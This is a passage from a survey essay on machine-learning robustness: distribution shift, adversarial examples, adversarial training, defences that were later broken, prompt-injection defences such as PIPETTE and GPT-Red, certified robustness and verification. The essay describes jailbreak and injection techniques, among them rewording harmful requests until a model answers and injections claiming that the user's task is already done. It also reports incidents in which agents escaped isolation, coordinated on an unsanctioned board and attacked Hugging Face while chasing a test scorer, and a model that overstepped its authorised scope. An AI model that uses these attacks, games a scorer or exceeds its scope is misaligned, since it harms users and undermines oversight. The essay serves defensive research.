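Invariant risk minimisation's early success on the coloured digits did not recur in a later comparison. The method originally reached about 67% accuracy when colour pointed to the wrong label, but *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022) reports 21.5%, against 21.1% for ordinary training. None of the other twelve established methods in that comparison exceeded 27.6%, although the paper's own new method reached 59.9%. The gap between the two results for invariant risk minimisation may come from how the researchers chose the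 settings.

Medical data gave a similar result. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) found that special methods clearly beat ordinary training only when a misleading cue was so strong that ordinary training relied on it completely. Even then, they did much worse than a model trained on data without the cue.

Li, Gouk and Hospedales (2022), in *Finding lost DG*, offer a theoretical explanation. They bound the error in a new environment using a measure of the model's flexibility, and conjecture that the methods differ mainly in how they trade flexibility against fit to the training data. If so, a developer can get the same benefit by limiting an ordinary model's flexibility, with the limit chosen by holding out each training environment in turn. Their DomainBed results support this advice, though they developed the theory after the disappointing results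 it explains.

### Data that already contain the shift

One model, OpenAI's CLIP, did rise well above the line. It was trained to match images from the web with their captions, and it lost far less accuracy than earlier models when the test images differed from ordinary ImageNet photographs. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) attributes this robustness mainly to the source of the training images. In its experiments, changing the source had a large effect on robustness, while the size of the data set, the use of language and the contrastive loss had little or no effect.

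CLIP may have seen images similar to the test images during training. One common test, ImageNet-R, consists of 30,000 paintings, toys, embroideries and other renditions, according to *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026). The web contains many such images. Earlier researchers had removed near copies of the test images from the training data and found that CLIP still did well, but many other renditions remained. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) removed those as well, leaving 57 million natural photographs. A CLIP model trained only on these photographs did much worse on renditions.

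So scale did help, mostly because the training data came to include the kinds of images that had counted as a shift. That solves the problem for someone who wants a program to recognise paintings. It also makes CLIP's scores on paintings poor evidence of how it would handle a kind of image that the web lacks.

Benchmark designers have had to build new tests. *LAION-C* (2025) is designed for vision models trained on web-scale data. In robotics, *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026) rebuilds a popular benchmark because the original test situations closely resembled the training ones. It makes some changes before the robot starts and others while the robot is working. For language models, *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) uses 192 pairs of familiar and unfamiliar data sets built from real requests. It compares models fine-tuned on the familiar requests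 with models fine-tuned on the unfamiliar ones, which separates the effect of the shift from the difficulty of the unfamiliar requests.

Recent results show that the problem remains. *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection* (2026) found that detectors of machine-written text, even when trained on several benchmarks, lost much of their accuracy on others. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that large-scale pretraining has generally made language models more robust to shifts, but that long inputs and conversations with many turns still cause trouble. The paper's probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity, had trouble with the same two shifts.

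### The standard test for adversarial images

The usual test of robustness to attack uses the 10,000 test photographs of CIFAR-10. An attacker may change each colour value by up to 8 steps out of 255. At this limit, the ordinary network in the study by Salvatore and colleagues had an accuracy of 0%. A program called AutoAttack runs four kinds of attack, and an image counts as correct only if the model withstands them all. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, collects the results and accepts stronger attacks from researchers.

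The best results come from adversarial training, but they are still far from perfect. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, investigated whether more scale would close the gap. They adversarially trained networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters on 5 million to 100 million artificial photographs, then fitted a formula to the loss:

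L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E.

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training images. The first term shrinks as the network grows, and the second shrinks as the data grow. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large network and infinite data. B and E depend on how closely the artificial photographs resemble real ones. If the resemblance were perfect, one version of the fitted law would give a loss of 0.53 after 10²⁵ arithmetic operations of training and 0.48 after infinitely many.

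The limit on accuracy under attack is about 90%. The best network that Bartoldson and colleagues trained reached 73.71% under attack, a record in 2024, and 93.68% on unaltered photographs. Training it took more than 10²¹ operations. The law predicts that matching people would take about 10³⁰ operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading processors of the time.

To measure human accuracy, three members of the research team tried to classify the 2,629 altered images that had fooled this network, and on average they got about 64% right. If they had also classified all the other images correctly, their overall accuracy would be 90.46%, close to the predicted limit. The researchers judged 727 of the images invalid because they no longer clearly showed the labelled object. On 39% of these, most people made the same mistake as the network. Without the invalid images, the network scored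 79.49% and people an estimated 96.46%.

No classifier can be expected to score 100% on this test, because some of the permitted changes alter what the picture shows. This first candidate cause accounts for only part of the gap. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* had found that such confusion was too rare to appear in standard image sets, but it measured distances between existing photographs, and an attack can create images unlike any of them. The human study's agreement with the predicted limit is encouraging, but the study was small, its attacks were aimed at the network rather than at people, and the prediction extends far beyond the range of the experiments.

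### Larger language models

*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024) studied models with 7.6 million to 14 billion parameters. In most of the tasks, the model classified text, for example as spam or not spam, so it was clear when an attack had succeeded. The main attack used the model's gradients to find ten tokens that would change its answer when added to the end of the text.

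Without adversarial training, larger models resisted attacks better on some tasks but not on others. For film reviews, the attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest model and less than 20% of the time against one with about 12 billion parameters. For spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million. Size made no difference when the task was to compare the lengths of two words. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) also found no consistent benefit from size alone. It tested three models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters from Qwen2.5, one of the two model families Howe and colleagues used.

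Adversarial training made models of every size more robust. On several tasks, five rounds of it reduced the attack's success rate from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5%. Larger models needed fewer examples to reach a given level of robustness, but they needed more computation overall because each example took more to process.

Attackers can use more compute too. Howe and colleagues calculated how much compute an attacker needs to keep succeeding 2% of the time as the defender uses more for adversarial training. For every model size, when the defender doubled its compute, the attacker had to less than double its own, so an attacker who matches each doubling gains ground. But the compute an attacker needed at the start rose with model size. If this continues, attacking a large enough model will eventually take more compute than defending it. This is a reason for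 cautious optimism about combining scale with adversarial training, at least against the attacks they tested.

### Longer reasoning

Developers can also use more computation when running a model, by letting a reasoning model write out more steps before it answers. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tested whether this makes models harder to attack. They used two early reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, and did not train them against the attacks.

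In one test, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem and ignore a marked passage, which the attacker filled with text urging it to answer 42. Longer attacks worked better, but at any given length, the success rate fell towards zero as the model reasoned for longer. The same happened in most tests of prompt injection, in which a web page contained an instruction to output a particular word.

Forty people also tried to make o1-preview break its content rules, without knowing which of five levels of reasoning it was using. They needed 11.0 attempts on average at the lowest level, about 16 at the middle three and 22.6 at the highest. Roughly doubling the number of attempts needed is an improvement, but it would not stop a persistent attacker. If each attempt had an independent 1 in 22.6 chance of success, someone who made 100 attempts would have about a 99% chance of succeeding at least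 once.

Longer reasoning did not help when it was unclear what the rules forbade. An automated attacker rewrote harmful requests until the model answered, usually within a few attempts at every level of reasoning. For example, a model that refuses to explain how to plagiarise without being caught may answer when asked how people did so in the past. Zaremba and colleagues blame the test's grader, which counted some answers as harmful that the model's policy allowed. That is plausible, but developers must still decide what the policy should allow. The lack of a specified rule is the fifth candidate cause, and a model cannot fix it by reasoning longer.

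Attackers can also interfere with the model's reasoning. One prompt made o1-mini reason less, which made other attacks more effective. In other cases, the model got stuck in long, unproductive reasoning. More reasoning helps on average, but at most settings, attacks succeeded more often when the reasoning was among the longest 5% than when it was of typical length.

Wu and Xiang (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, later confirmed that more inference-time compute makes smaller, openly available models more robust, but found that longer reasoning consistently makes them less robust when attackers can see the reasoning. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) proposes that extra reasoning helps most when the attacked input resembles the training data. Its experiments support this, since models that were already robust gained the most and weaker models gained when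 the attacks were milder. CLIP similarly depended on familiar data.

### What a trend line can predict

A fitted trend can predict average robustness well. The law of Bartoldson and colleagues predicted the loss on two sets of artificial photographs that they had not used to fit it. It also implied that earlier researchers had used too large a network and too little data. With the same amount of computation, a network less than a third of the size reached 71.59% accuracy under attack, against 70.69% for the earlier one. The law does not explain why networks are fragile, but it meets much of the second standard for solving a failure, which is to predict how often the failure will occur.

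Carchidi (2026), in *Making Machine Learning Safe for the World*, argues that benchmark scores for language models have risen without matching improvements in real-world reliability or guarantees of performance. In measurements of image classifiers, however, accuracy after a distribution shift often rises with accuracy before it, so the claim about reliability need not hold for machine learning in general. The claim about guarantees is correct, because a trend in average accuracy does not guarantee how a model will perform on a particular input.

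A trend in robustness measured under attack also depends on which attacks the researchers used. A better attack could lower the whole curve, and the earlier measurements don't reveal by how much. Howe and colleagues saw something like this when they trained models against an attacker's tokens at the end of the text, then moved the tokens. The larger models kept most of their robustness when the tokens came 90% of the way through, but no model of any size reliably resisted tokens at the beginning. Testing more models against the original attack would not have revealed this weakness.

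A similar limitation applies to natural shifts. To draw the line that Miller and colleagues describe, researchers must first measure several models on labelled data from after the shift. They can then predict another model's accuracy on that same shift. A hospital with no labelled slides cannot draw its own line, and a line from another hospital may not apply.

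## Repairs without a theory: tested defences and deployed systems

Developers releasing a model cannot wait for a theory of learning, so they usually have to rely on patches. Researchers have published such patches for more than a decade, and other researchers have tried to break them.

### Training against the worst change

One repair for image classifiers has lasted. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed adversarial training in 2014, and Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave it its standard form as a min-max problem:

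minimise over θ the average of [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

Here S is the set of changes that the attacker may make to an input x with label y. In the inner problem, the attacker looks for the permitted change δ that raises the loss L the most. In the outer problem, the developer looks for parameters θ that keep this worst loss small on average. If S contains only "no change", the formula describes ordinary training.

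There is a formula for the worst change to a linear classifier's input, but none is known for a deep network, so Mądry and colleagues search for that change in small moves. Suppose each colour value, on a scale from 0 to 255, may change by at most 8, and each move changes it by 2. The search starts at a random point within the limit. At each move, it calculates whether raising or lowering each colour value would increase the loss, and shifts the value by 2 in that direction. If a move would take a value more than 8 from the original, the search sets it to exactly 8 from the original. After several moves, the network trains on the altered photograph with its correct label, and the next search attacks the updated network.

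That last step is probably the main reason the method has lasted. After training fixes one weakness, the next search looks for another, so training is never limited to attacks that worked on an earlier version of the network.

If the search always found the worst permitted change, a small loss there for every example would mean that no permitted change could fool the network on those examples. To see how likely the search was to miss the worst change, Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points on each of a few test images. The searches ended at changes that were far apart but had nearly the same loss, with no outliers. The researchers conjectured that no other attack based only on gradients would do much better. This is good evidence that the search is hard to beat, but it is not a certificate, because a rare, worse change could still exist.

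Their best networks correctly classified more than 89% of handwritten digits and 46% of CIFAR-10 photographs under the strongest attacks they tried. Bartoldson and colleagues also used adversarial training to set a record of 73.71% in 2024. According to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), adversarial training still scales poorly with model size, does not protect against kinds of change not used in training, and lowers accuracy on unaltered inputs.

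Adversarial training is more than an ad hoc fix, because it has a precisely defined objective to minimise. But it does not explain why ordinary networks are fragile, and the objective does not predict how small the loss will become.

### The record of broken defences

Most other defences have failed when someone seriously tried to break them. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from papers accepted by ICLR that year. None came with a proof, and their designers claimed that all nine withstood an attacker with full knowledge of the network. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, which made it hard for standard attacks to calculate how to change an image but left the adversarial examples in place.

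New attacks completely broke six of the seven defences that hid their gradients, cutting their accuracy to between 0% and 9%, and partly broke the seventh, cutting its accuracy to 55%. These figures exclude any adversarial training that the designers had combined with their defence. The other two defences were both forms of adversarial training. The method of Mądry and colleagues kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and the other kept 15% against changes about half as large.

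Athalye and colleagues also described signs that a test is defective. For example, an attacker who may change an image without limit can replace a picture of a dog with one of a cat, so the accuracy of any classifier should fall to 0%. If it doesn't, the attack is not working properly, and its failure to fool the classifier with smaller changes is not evidence of robustness.

Designers then began to test their defences with adaptive attacks, but often not thoroughly enough. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) circumvented thirteen defences from leading conferences whose designers had tried such attacks. No single strategy would have worked against all thirteen. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, because each must be carefully tuned to its target.

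Defences for language models also proved weaker than first reported. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested twelve defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of the original papers had reported that attacks almost never succeeded, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

| Type of defence | What it does | Success rate of the new attacks |
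|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Adds instructions or markers to the model's input | Above 95% for all three |
| Training on collected attacks | Trains the model to resist known kinds of attack | 96% to 100% for all three |
| Filtering | Uses a separate classifier to block suspicious text | Above 90% for three, 71% for one |
| Secret checks | Runs a test that the attacker supposedly does not know about | 95% for one, and success in every case for the other |

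The rates come from different benchmarks, so they do not show which type is best. More than 500 people also competed in a contest to break some of the defences. On a selected set of scenarios, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while at least one person succeeded in every scenario.

The defences in the second row were trained on attacks, as in adversarial training, yet one of them, Meta-SecAlign, let through 96% of adaptive attacks, compared with 2% of the attacks in a fixed benchmark. Nasr and colleagues attribute this to training on attacks prepared in advance. They argue from experience with images that training produces meaningful robustness only when it searches for new attacks as it goes, and then only against the kind of attack it searches for.

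These counts cannot be used to estimate what share of all defences would fail. The 2018 evaluation covered almost every paper of its type at one conference, but the defences in the other two were chosen for variety. Nasr and colleagues also gave their attackers ample computing power, because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken at all, not how much computing power that would take. They counted a defence as broken even if defeating it took a day on a cluster of processors, although such a defence would stop many casual attackers.

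### Thousands of attacks with few ideas

Automated tools can now produce thousands of successful attacks, so a developer might hope to make up for the weakness of collected attacks by collecting many more. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests this idea on prompt injection against agents, which are language models that use tools such as email or banking software on a user's behalf.

They ran two existing attack generators, RL-Hammer and PISmith, against small language models on 560 practice tasks. Every injection that worked went into a training set. They then retrained the models on each set in two ways. In reinforcement learning, the model earned a reward only if it finished the user's task without obeying the injection. In imitation, it learned to copy what the original model had done when there was no injection. Finally, they tried three unfamiliar attacks on 40 tasks from another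 benchmark and recorded the success rate of whichever attack did best.

PISmith hijacked the model Qwen3-4B in 68.75% of the practice tasks and collected 7,132 successful injections, compared with 33.39% and 4,282 for RL-Hammer. But training on PISmith's larger set protected the model less. After reinforcement learning on that set, the best unfamiliar attack hijacked the model in 47.5% of the tests, compared with 27.5% after the same training on RL-Hammer's set. The table also includes a third set, collected by the researchers' own system, PIPETTE.

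| Model and training method | RL-Hammer's set | PISmith's set | PIPETTE's set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 27.5% | 47.5% | 20.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, imitation | 15.0% | 12.5% | 2.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reinforcement learning | 25.0% | 27.5% | 10.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, imitation | 15.0% | 20.0% | 5.0% |

The sample is small. Zorz (2026) points out in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands of times* that 47.5% against 27.5% is 19 tasks against 11. If the two models were equally vulnerable and the tasks were independent, a gap of eight or more tasks would appear about 8% of the time. In the other three rows, the results for PISmith's and RL-Hammer's sets differ by only one or two tasks, and in one of those rows PISmith's set did better. The evidence that the larger set made the models worse is therefore weak. The evidence is clearer that PISmith's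 much greater success as an attacker did not consistently help the defender.

The tasks were also unusually hard, because the researchers chose them from those where simple attacks had already hijacked the unprotected Qwen3-4B. The percentages therefore do not estimate how often an agent would fail in everyday use.

PIPETTE's set was the largest (8,299 injections for Qwen3-4B) and gave the best result in every row, so size itself was not the problem. He and colleagues think that the older sets lacked variety. Rewarding a generator for each success does little to push it towards a second method once the first one works. If claiming that the user's task is already finished hijacks an agent, the generator may repeat that claim in thousands of wordings. Both older generators include measures against repetition, but these compare wording, so RL-Hammer could satisfy its measure by changing capital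 letters or adding irrelevant text.

PIPETTE compares methods instead. One language model describes how each successful injection redirects the agent, and an algorithm condenses the descriptions into 32 basic methods. A second language model then grades, from 0 to 1, how fully the known methods explain each new injection. The generator earns an extra reward of

success × (1 − grade),

where success is 1 if the injection works and 0 if it doesn't. A familiar trick in new words might get a grade of 0.9 and earn 0.1. A working injection with a grade of 0.2 would earn 0.8, and a novel one that fails would earn nothing. The system rebuilds its list of methods every 25 training steps, so the generator can't keep earning the reward by repeating one new idea.

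He and colleagues also measured how well the methods in each collection explained a family of attacks that none of the generators had seen. For Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer's collection levelled off at a score of about 0.20, while PIPETTE's reached about 0.60. This fits their explanation, but they have not checked the grading model against human judgements. The three collections also differ in size and in how the generators sampled attacks, and the researchers do not claim that lack of variety is the only cause.

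The training method mattered at least as much as the choice of training set. On PISmith's set, Qwen3-4B had a worst rate of 12.5% after imitation and 47.5% after reinforcement learning. Some of the gain from imitation may come from agents doing less, since an agent that stops early has fewer chances to obey an injection. After imitation on the same set, Llama-3.1-8B completed only 16.49% of ordinary tasks, down from 40.21%.

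The full PIPETTE system therefore also trains the agent to check whether each action serves the user's request. It rewards or penalises individual tokens, which gives the agent more specific feedback than a single score for the whole task. With this training, Qwen3-4B completed 64.95% of ordinary tasks, slightly more than the 61.86% before.

The researchers then tested three models against attackers who could revise an injection about 250 times per task. The attackers succeeded in 0% to 10% of the 40 tasks, depending on the model. The highest rate was for GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI. Before the training, the same attack had hijacked it in 92.5% of the tasks.

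That is a large improvement, but the attacks came from a small language model with no instructions tailored to PIPETTE. Results for another defence, Meta-SecAlign, show how much the choice of attack can matter. In the tests by He and colleagues, persistent attackers hijacked a model with this defence in at most 12.5% of the tasks, whereas the attack by Nasr and colleagues succeeded 96% of the time. The two tests are not directly comparable, and the unprotected model in the newer test was already hard to hijack. Still, the low rates for PIPETTE need confirmation from people who set out to break it.

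### What repairs have achieved

Repeated testing and retraining can make a product much harder to attack. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an attack model trained against a group of defending models. The attacker earned rewards for causing failures, and the defenders earned them for resisting and finishing their tasks, so each side had to adapt as the other improved. This resembles the min-max problem, with a language model searching for attacks. OpenAI then used the trained attacker to produce injections for training GPT-5.6.

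OpenAI reports that the attacker succeeded against an older model, GPT-5.1, in 84% of a set of unfamiliar scenarios, while human testers succeeded in 13%. An early version of the attacker discovered a class of attack that worked more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 but less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol. On the company's hardest test of direct injections, GPT-5.6 Sol failed one sixth as often as the best model of four months earlier. OpenAI says that the training did not reduce general capabilities or make the model refuse more legitimate requests. OpenAI was measuring its own product, but the results are much better than the record of broken defences would suggest.

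GPT-5.6 Sol failed on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections. GPT-Red also supplied training data for the model, so an attacker with other methods might do better. The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI* reports that about 3.8% of "stronger" injections still succeed. Even at 0.05%, an attacker who made 1,000 independent attempts would have about a 39% chance of succeeding at least once.

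Filters can also help, and a developer can add one without retraining the model. He and colleagues tested two filters that check the material an agent reads. On Qwen3-4B, standard attacks succeeded 33.29% of the time with no filter, 10.29% with PromptGuard and 3.33% with PIGuard. When there was no attack, the agent completed about as many tasks with the filters as without them. But during attacks, it completed 44.48% of users' tasks with no filter, 25.52% with PromptGuard and 33.76% with PIGuard. When the filters detect an injection, they discard the whole document, including the information the user needs.

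PromptGuard's results also varied widely around its average, as it stopped two of the five kinds of attack completely but let through 31.19% of another. The adaptive attacks of Nasr and colleagues got past PromptGuard more than 90% of the time and PIGuard 71% of the time, and combining several filters did not solve the problem. These measurements show how easily attackers get through, which Vassilev's theorem does not. Nasr and colleagues still recommend filters as a limited part of a defence because they block unsophisticated attacks.

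AI systems can now do some of the repair work too. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that automated researchers had mitigated all ten of the failures they were assigned. This is encouraging for the speed of repair, but it does not show whether the fixes would hold on other failures. Anthropic's earlier experiments on reward hacking give reason for doubt, since the benefits of safety training on conversations did not fully carry over to the model's work as an agent.

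### Failures in deployed systems

Developers of deployed systems no longer promise a complete repair for prompt injection. In December 2025, OpenAI wrote in *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* that the problem, like scams on the web, is unlikely ever to be fully solved. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) gave a technical reason the same month in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*.

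In SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into a form that should contain only data, such as a name. Programmers can prevent this by sending the database commands and data separately. A language model receives the user's instructions and the text of an email as one sequence of tokens, and nothing in its design enforces a boundary between them. The NCSC therefore warned that prompt injection might never be fully preventable in the way SQL injection is, and advised developers to limit the damage it can do. Its argument concerns the design of current language models, so it does not rule out a safe system that contains one, though such a system would have to restrict what the model can do, whatever it reads.

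Many failures of deployed agents have little to do with learning. NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* summarises six months of tests by its security team. When the team exploited an agent, it usually found the same faults: unauthorised people could use the agent, its tools could run any code, nothing restricted its outgoing network connections, or it could read passwords and keys in plain text. An engineer can correct each fault without changing the model. NVIDIA recommends controls that operate outside the model, and reports that attackers routinely got past safeguards that relied on prompts or on a second language model as a judge.

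Most incidents combine a failure of the model with a failure of the system around it. OpenAI let GPT-Red attack an AI agent that ran a vending machine in its office. GPT-Red got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order another item worth more than $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order. The agent followed instructions it should have ignored, which is a failure of learning. But $0.50 was the lowest price the system allowed, and someone could have set a higher minimum for expensive goods. A conventional program could also have checked who was cancelling the order.

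A much more serious incident occurred in July 2026, when AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. OpenAI concluded in its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) that its own agents, which were being tested on their hacking ability, had probably carried out the attack. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated separately and found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged messages on an unsanctioned board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. According to METR, the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test's scorer worked.

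The agents' escape from isolation was a failure of containment, while their pursuit of the scorer looks like reward hacking, a failure of learning. Effective isolation would have kept them from reaching Hugging Face whatever they were trying to do, and the weak isolation would have done no harm if they had kept to the task as its designers intended. Better isolation could therefore prevent a repeat without changing what the agents had learned, but its success would not show that weak isolation had been the only cause.

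In the case of GPT-6.1 Astra, the problem lay more clearly in the model itself. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved the planned release because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. Testing found the problem before release without a theory. But the result does not identify the cause, and two possible causes call for different repairs. The training reward may have failed to penalise overstepping, or the training procedure may have produced a tendency to overstep that the reward never favoured.

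Case reports seldom settle such questions because they lack a controlled comparison. An incident happens once, in uncontrolled conditions, and the developer may then change the model, its permissions and its monitoring all at once. The same difficulty arose in Kopanitsa's study of clinical systems. Investigators could learn more by rebuilding an incident in a simulation and changing one thing at a time, as Langosco and colleagues did with the coin. That requires the developer to save the model, its instructions and a record of its surroundings at the time of the failure.

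## Guarantees in working systems: certificates, verification and restricted design

A repair checked only by tests may fail against the next attack. For some failures, engineers can prove that no attack within stated limits will succeed. The proof may cover a classifier's answers to slightly altered inputs, or the ordinary software that controls what a model's output can affect.

### A majority vote over noisy copies

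Randomised smoothing turns an ordinary classifier into one whose answers come with robustness certificates. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) proved how strong those certificates can be.

1. Make many copies of the photograph, and add independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to every colour value, on a scale from 0 to 1.
2. Classify each copy with an ordinary network.
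3. Return the most common label, or decline to answer if the vote is too close.

Suppose that the winning label gets a share p of the votes and the runner-up gets a share q. No change to the photograph shorter than

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q))

can alter the winner, where Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a number of standard deviations, as before. With noise of 0.5 and vote shares of 90% and 10%, the two values of Φ⁻¹ are 1.28 and −1.28, so R is 0.25 × 2.56, or 0.64.

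The proof is short when there are only two labels. The noisy copies form a round cloud centred on the photograph, and the network labels 90% of the cloud "cat" and 10% "dog". When an attacker changes the photograph, the whole cloud moves. Nothing else is known about the network, so the proof has to cover the arrangement of "dog" answers that would take the most votes from "cat". Moving the cloud raises its density by the largest factor at the points furthest ahead in the direction of the move. In the worst case, the "dog" answers therefore fill everything beyond a flat boundary at right angles to the move.

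That boundary must be 1.28 standard deviations from the centre, a distance of 0.64, to cut off 10% of the original cloud. If the attacker moves the photograph 0.3 towards it, "cat" still gets 75% of the votes. At 0.64 the vote is tied. With any other network that has the same original vote shares, "cat" gets at least as many votes after the same move, which proves the certificate. Cohen and colleagues also proved that nobody can certify a larger radius from the vote shares alone, because the network might have that flat boundary.

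In practice, the developer must estimate the vote shares from a sample. Cohen and colleagues used 100 noisy copies to guess the winner and another 100,000 to find a lower limit on its share, with at most a 0.1% chance that the certificate is wrong. If 90,000 of the 100,000 copies get the winning label, the certified radius falls only slightly, to 0.63. But even a unanimous vote certifies a radius of only about 3.8 times the noise level. Certifying one ImageNet photograph took 110 seconds on the hardware of the time, while classifying it with 100 copies took 0.15 seconds.

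With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, a radius of 0.64 limits the total length of the change across all values. In a 32 × 32 colour image, which has 3,072 values, an attacker who changes every value equally can move each by 0.64/√3,072, or about 3 steps out of 255. In a 224 × 224 image, which has 150,528 values, the same radius allows only 0.42 of a step per value. More noise increases the radius, and Cohen and colleagues point out that people can still recognise a large image through noise that would ruin a small one. If the tolerable noise grew in proportion to the width of the image, the limit per value would stay at about 3 steps, but that assumption may be too optimistic for a detailed photograph.

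More noise also makes the photographs harder to classify. The researchers trained networks on noisy ImageNet photographs and measured certified accuracy, the share of test images that got the right label and a certificate of at least a given radius. Certified accuracy was 49% at a radius of 0.5, 37% at 1.0 and 12% at 3.0. The same classifiers correctly labelled 67%, 57% and 44% of unaltered photographs.

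Later work raised the first of these figures without changing the theorem. In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2022), Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues removed the noise from each copy with an image-generating model, then ran a standard classifier on the result. They certified 71% of ImageNet photographs at a radius of 0.5.

Smoothing is a principled repair because its guarantee holds against every attack within the radius, including attacks that nobody has invented. The theorem does not explain why networks are fragile. It would hold even for a network that assigned labels at random, so a certificate does not show that a label is correct. Carchidi separates guaranteed performance into accuracy and consistency, and a certificate provides only a form of consistency, in which nearby images get the same answer. On X-rays from a new hospital, a smoothed classifier could give wrong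 diagnoses with large certified radii.

The guarantee is also specific to one measure of distance. According to *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022), some researchers have adapted smoothing to sets of changes with other shapes, and others have proved limits on what smoothing can achieve.

### Checking a trained network

Unlike smoothing, which replaces the network with a vote, verification aims to prove that no permitted change to the input alters the original network's output. The main technique, bound propagation, calculates the range of values each neuron could take, layer by layer.

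For example, suppose a network has one input x, which the attacker can set anywhere between −1 and 1. It has two ReLU neurons, max(0, x) and max(0, −x), and its output is 1.5 minus their sum. The network classifies the input as "cat" if the output is above 0. Each neuron lies between 0 and 1, so simple ranges guarantee only that the output is at least 1.5 − 2 = −0.5, which does not prove that the classification is always "cat". This bound is too loose because simple ranges allow both neurons to equal 1 at once, which is impossible because x cannot be both positive and negative.

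A better method bounds each neuron by a straight line in x. For x between −1 and 1, max(0, x) is at most (1 + x)/2, and max(0, −x) is at most (1 − x)/2. When the verifier adds these bounds, x cancels, so the two neurons sum to at most 1. The output is therefore at least 0.5, which completes the proof.

In a large network, the straight lines are also only approximate. At x = 0, for instance, the line (1 + x)/2 gives 0.5 although the neuron's value is 0. When the bounds are too loose, the verifier picks a neuron and splits the problem into two cases, one where the neuron's input is positive and one where it is negative. Within each case the neuron is exactly a straight line. This method, called branch and bound, settles the question for any ReLU network given enough time. But each split can double the number of cases, so 40 splits could produce about a trillion.

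Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report results for such methods in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. One benchmark has 45 networks, each with five inputs and 300 neurons, that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. When researchers first checked these networks, a single question could take days, and some checks never finished. In 2025, three tools answered all 186 questions, with a limit of about two minutes per question.

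The largest network in the competition, an ImageNet classifier, has 138 million parameters. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled all 18 properties it was given for this network, proving 17 and finding a counterexample to the other, but some of them allowed the attacker to change only a single pixel. On two vision transformers with fewer than 80,000 parameters each, α,β-CROWN proved robustness for 125 of 200 images when every colour value could change by one step out of 255. The α,β-CROWN team, which proposed this benchmark, had already removed images that were easy to verify and images that a standard attack could cause the network to misclassify. The number of parameters is therefore a poor guide to difficulty, which also depends on the architecture and on how much the attacker may change.

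Memory is another limit, because current tools must fit the weights and the bounds onto a single graphics processor. A large language model has thousands of times as many parameters as the networks in most of these benchmarks.

### Certified and measured robustness

The share of inputs proved robust is a lower limit on a network's robustness, and the share that no attack has broken is an upper limit. In the competition's benchmark for CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, α,β-CROWN proved robustness for 100 of 200 images and found counterexamples for 29, so the true share of robust images lies between 50% and 85.5%. On TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, it lies between 68.5% and 81%. These figures do not estimate the networks' overall robustness, because the α,β-CROWN team, which also proposed both benchmarks, removed images that a simple verifier could prove robust and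 left the hard cases.

The gap between accuracy under attack and certified accuracy is also wide on the standard CIFAR-10 test, in which each colour value can change by up to 8 steps. Bartoldson and colleagues reached 73.71% accuracy under attack, while SortNet, a specially designed network by Zhang and colleagues (2022), had a certified accuracy of about 40%. Smoothing with noise of standard deviation 0.5 does not easily close this gap. A change of 8 steps in all 3,072 values has a length of 1.74, and certifying against a change of that length requires all but about one in 4,000 noisy copies to get the same label.

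Some of the difference may be real fragility that attacks have missed, and some comes from the looseness of the proofs. Networks trained to be easy to verify also tend to be less accurate on ordinary images. A developer may have to choose between a classifier with a higher measured score and one with a lower score that no future attack can reduce.

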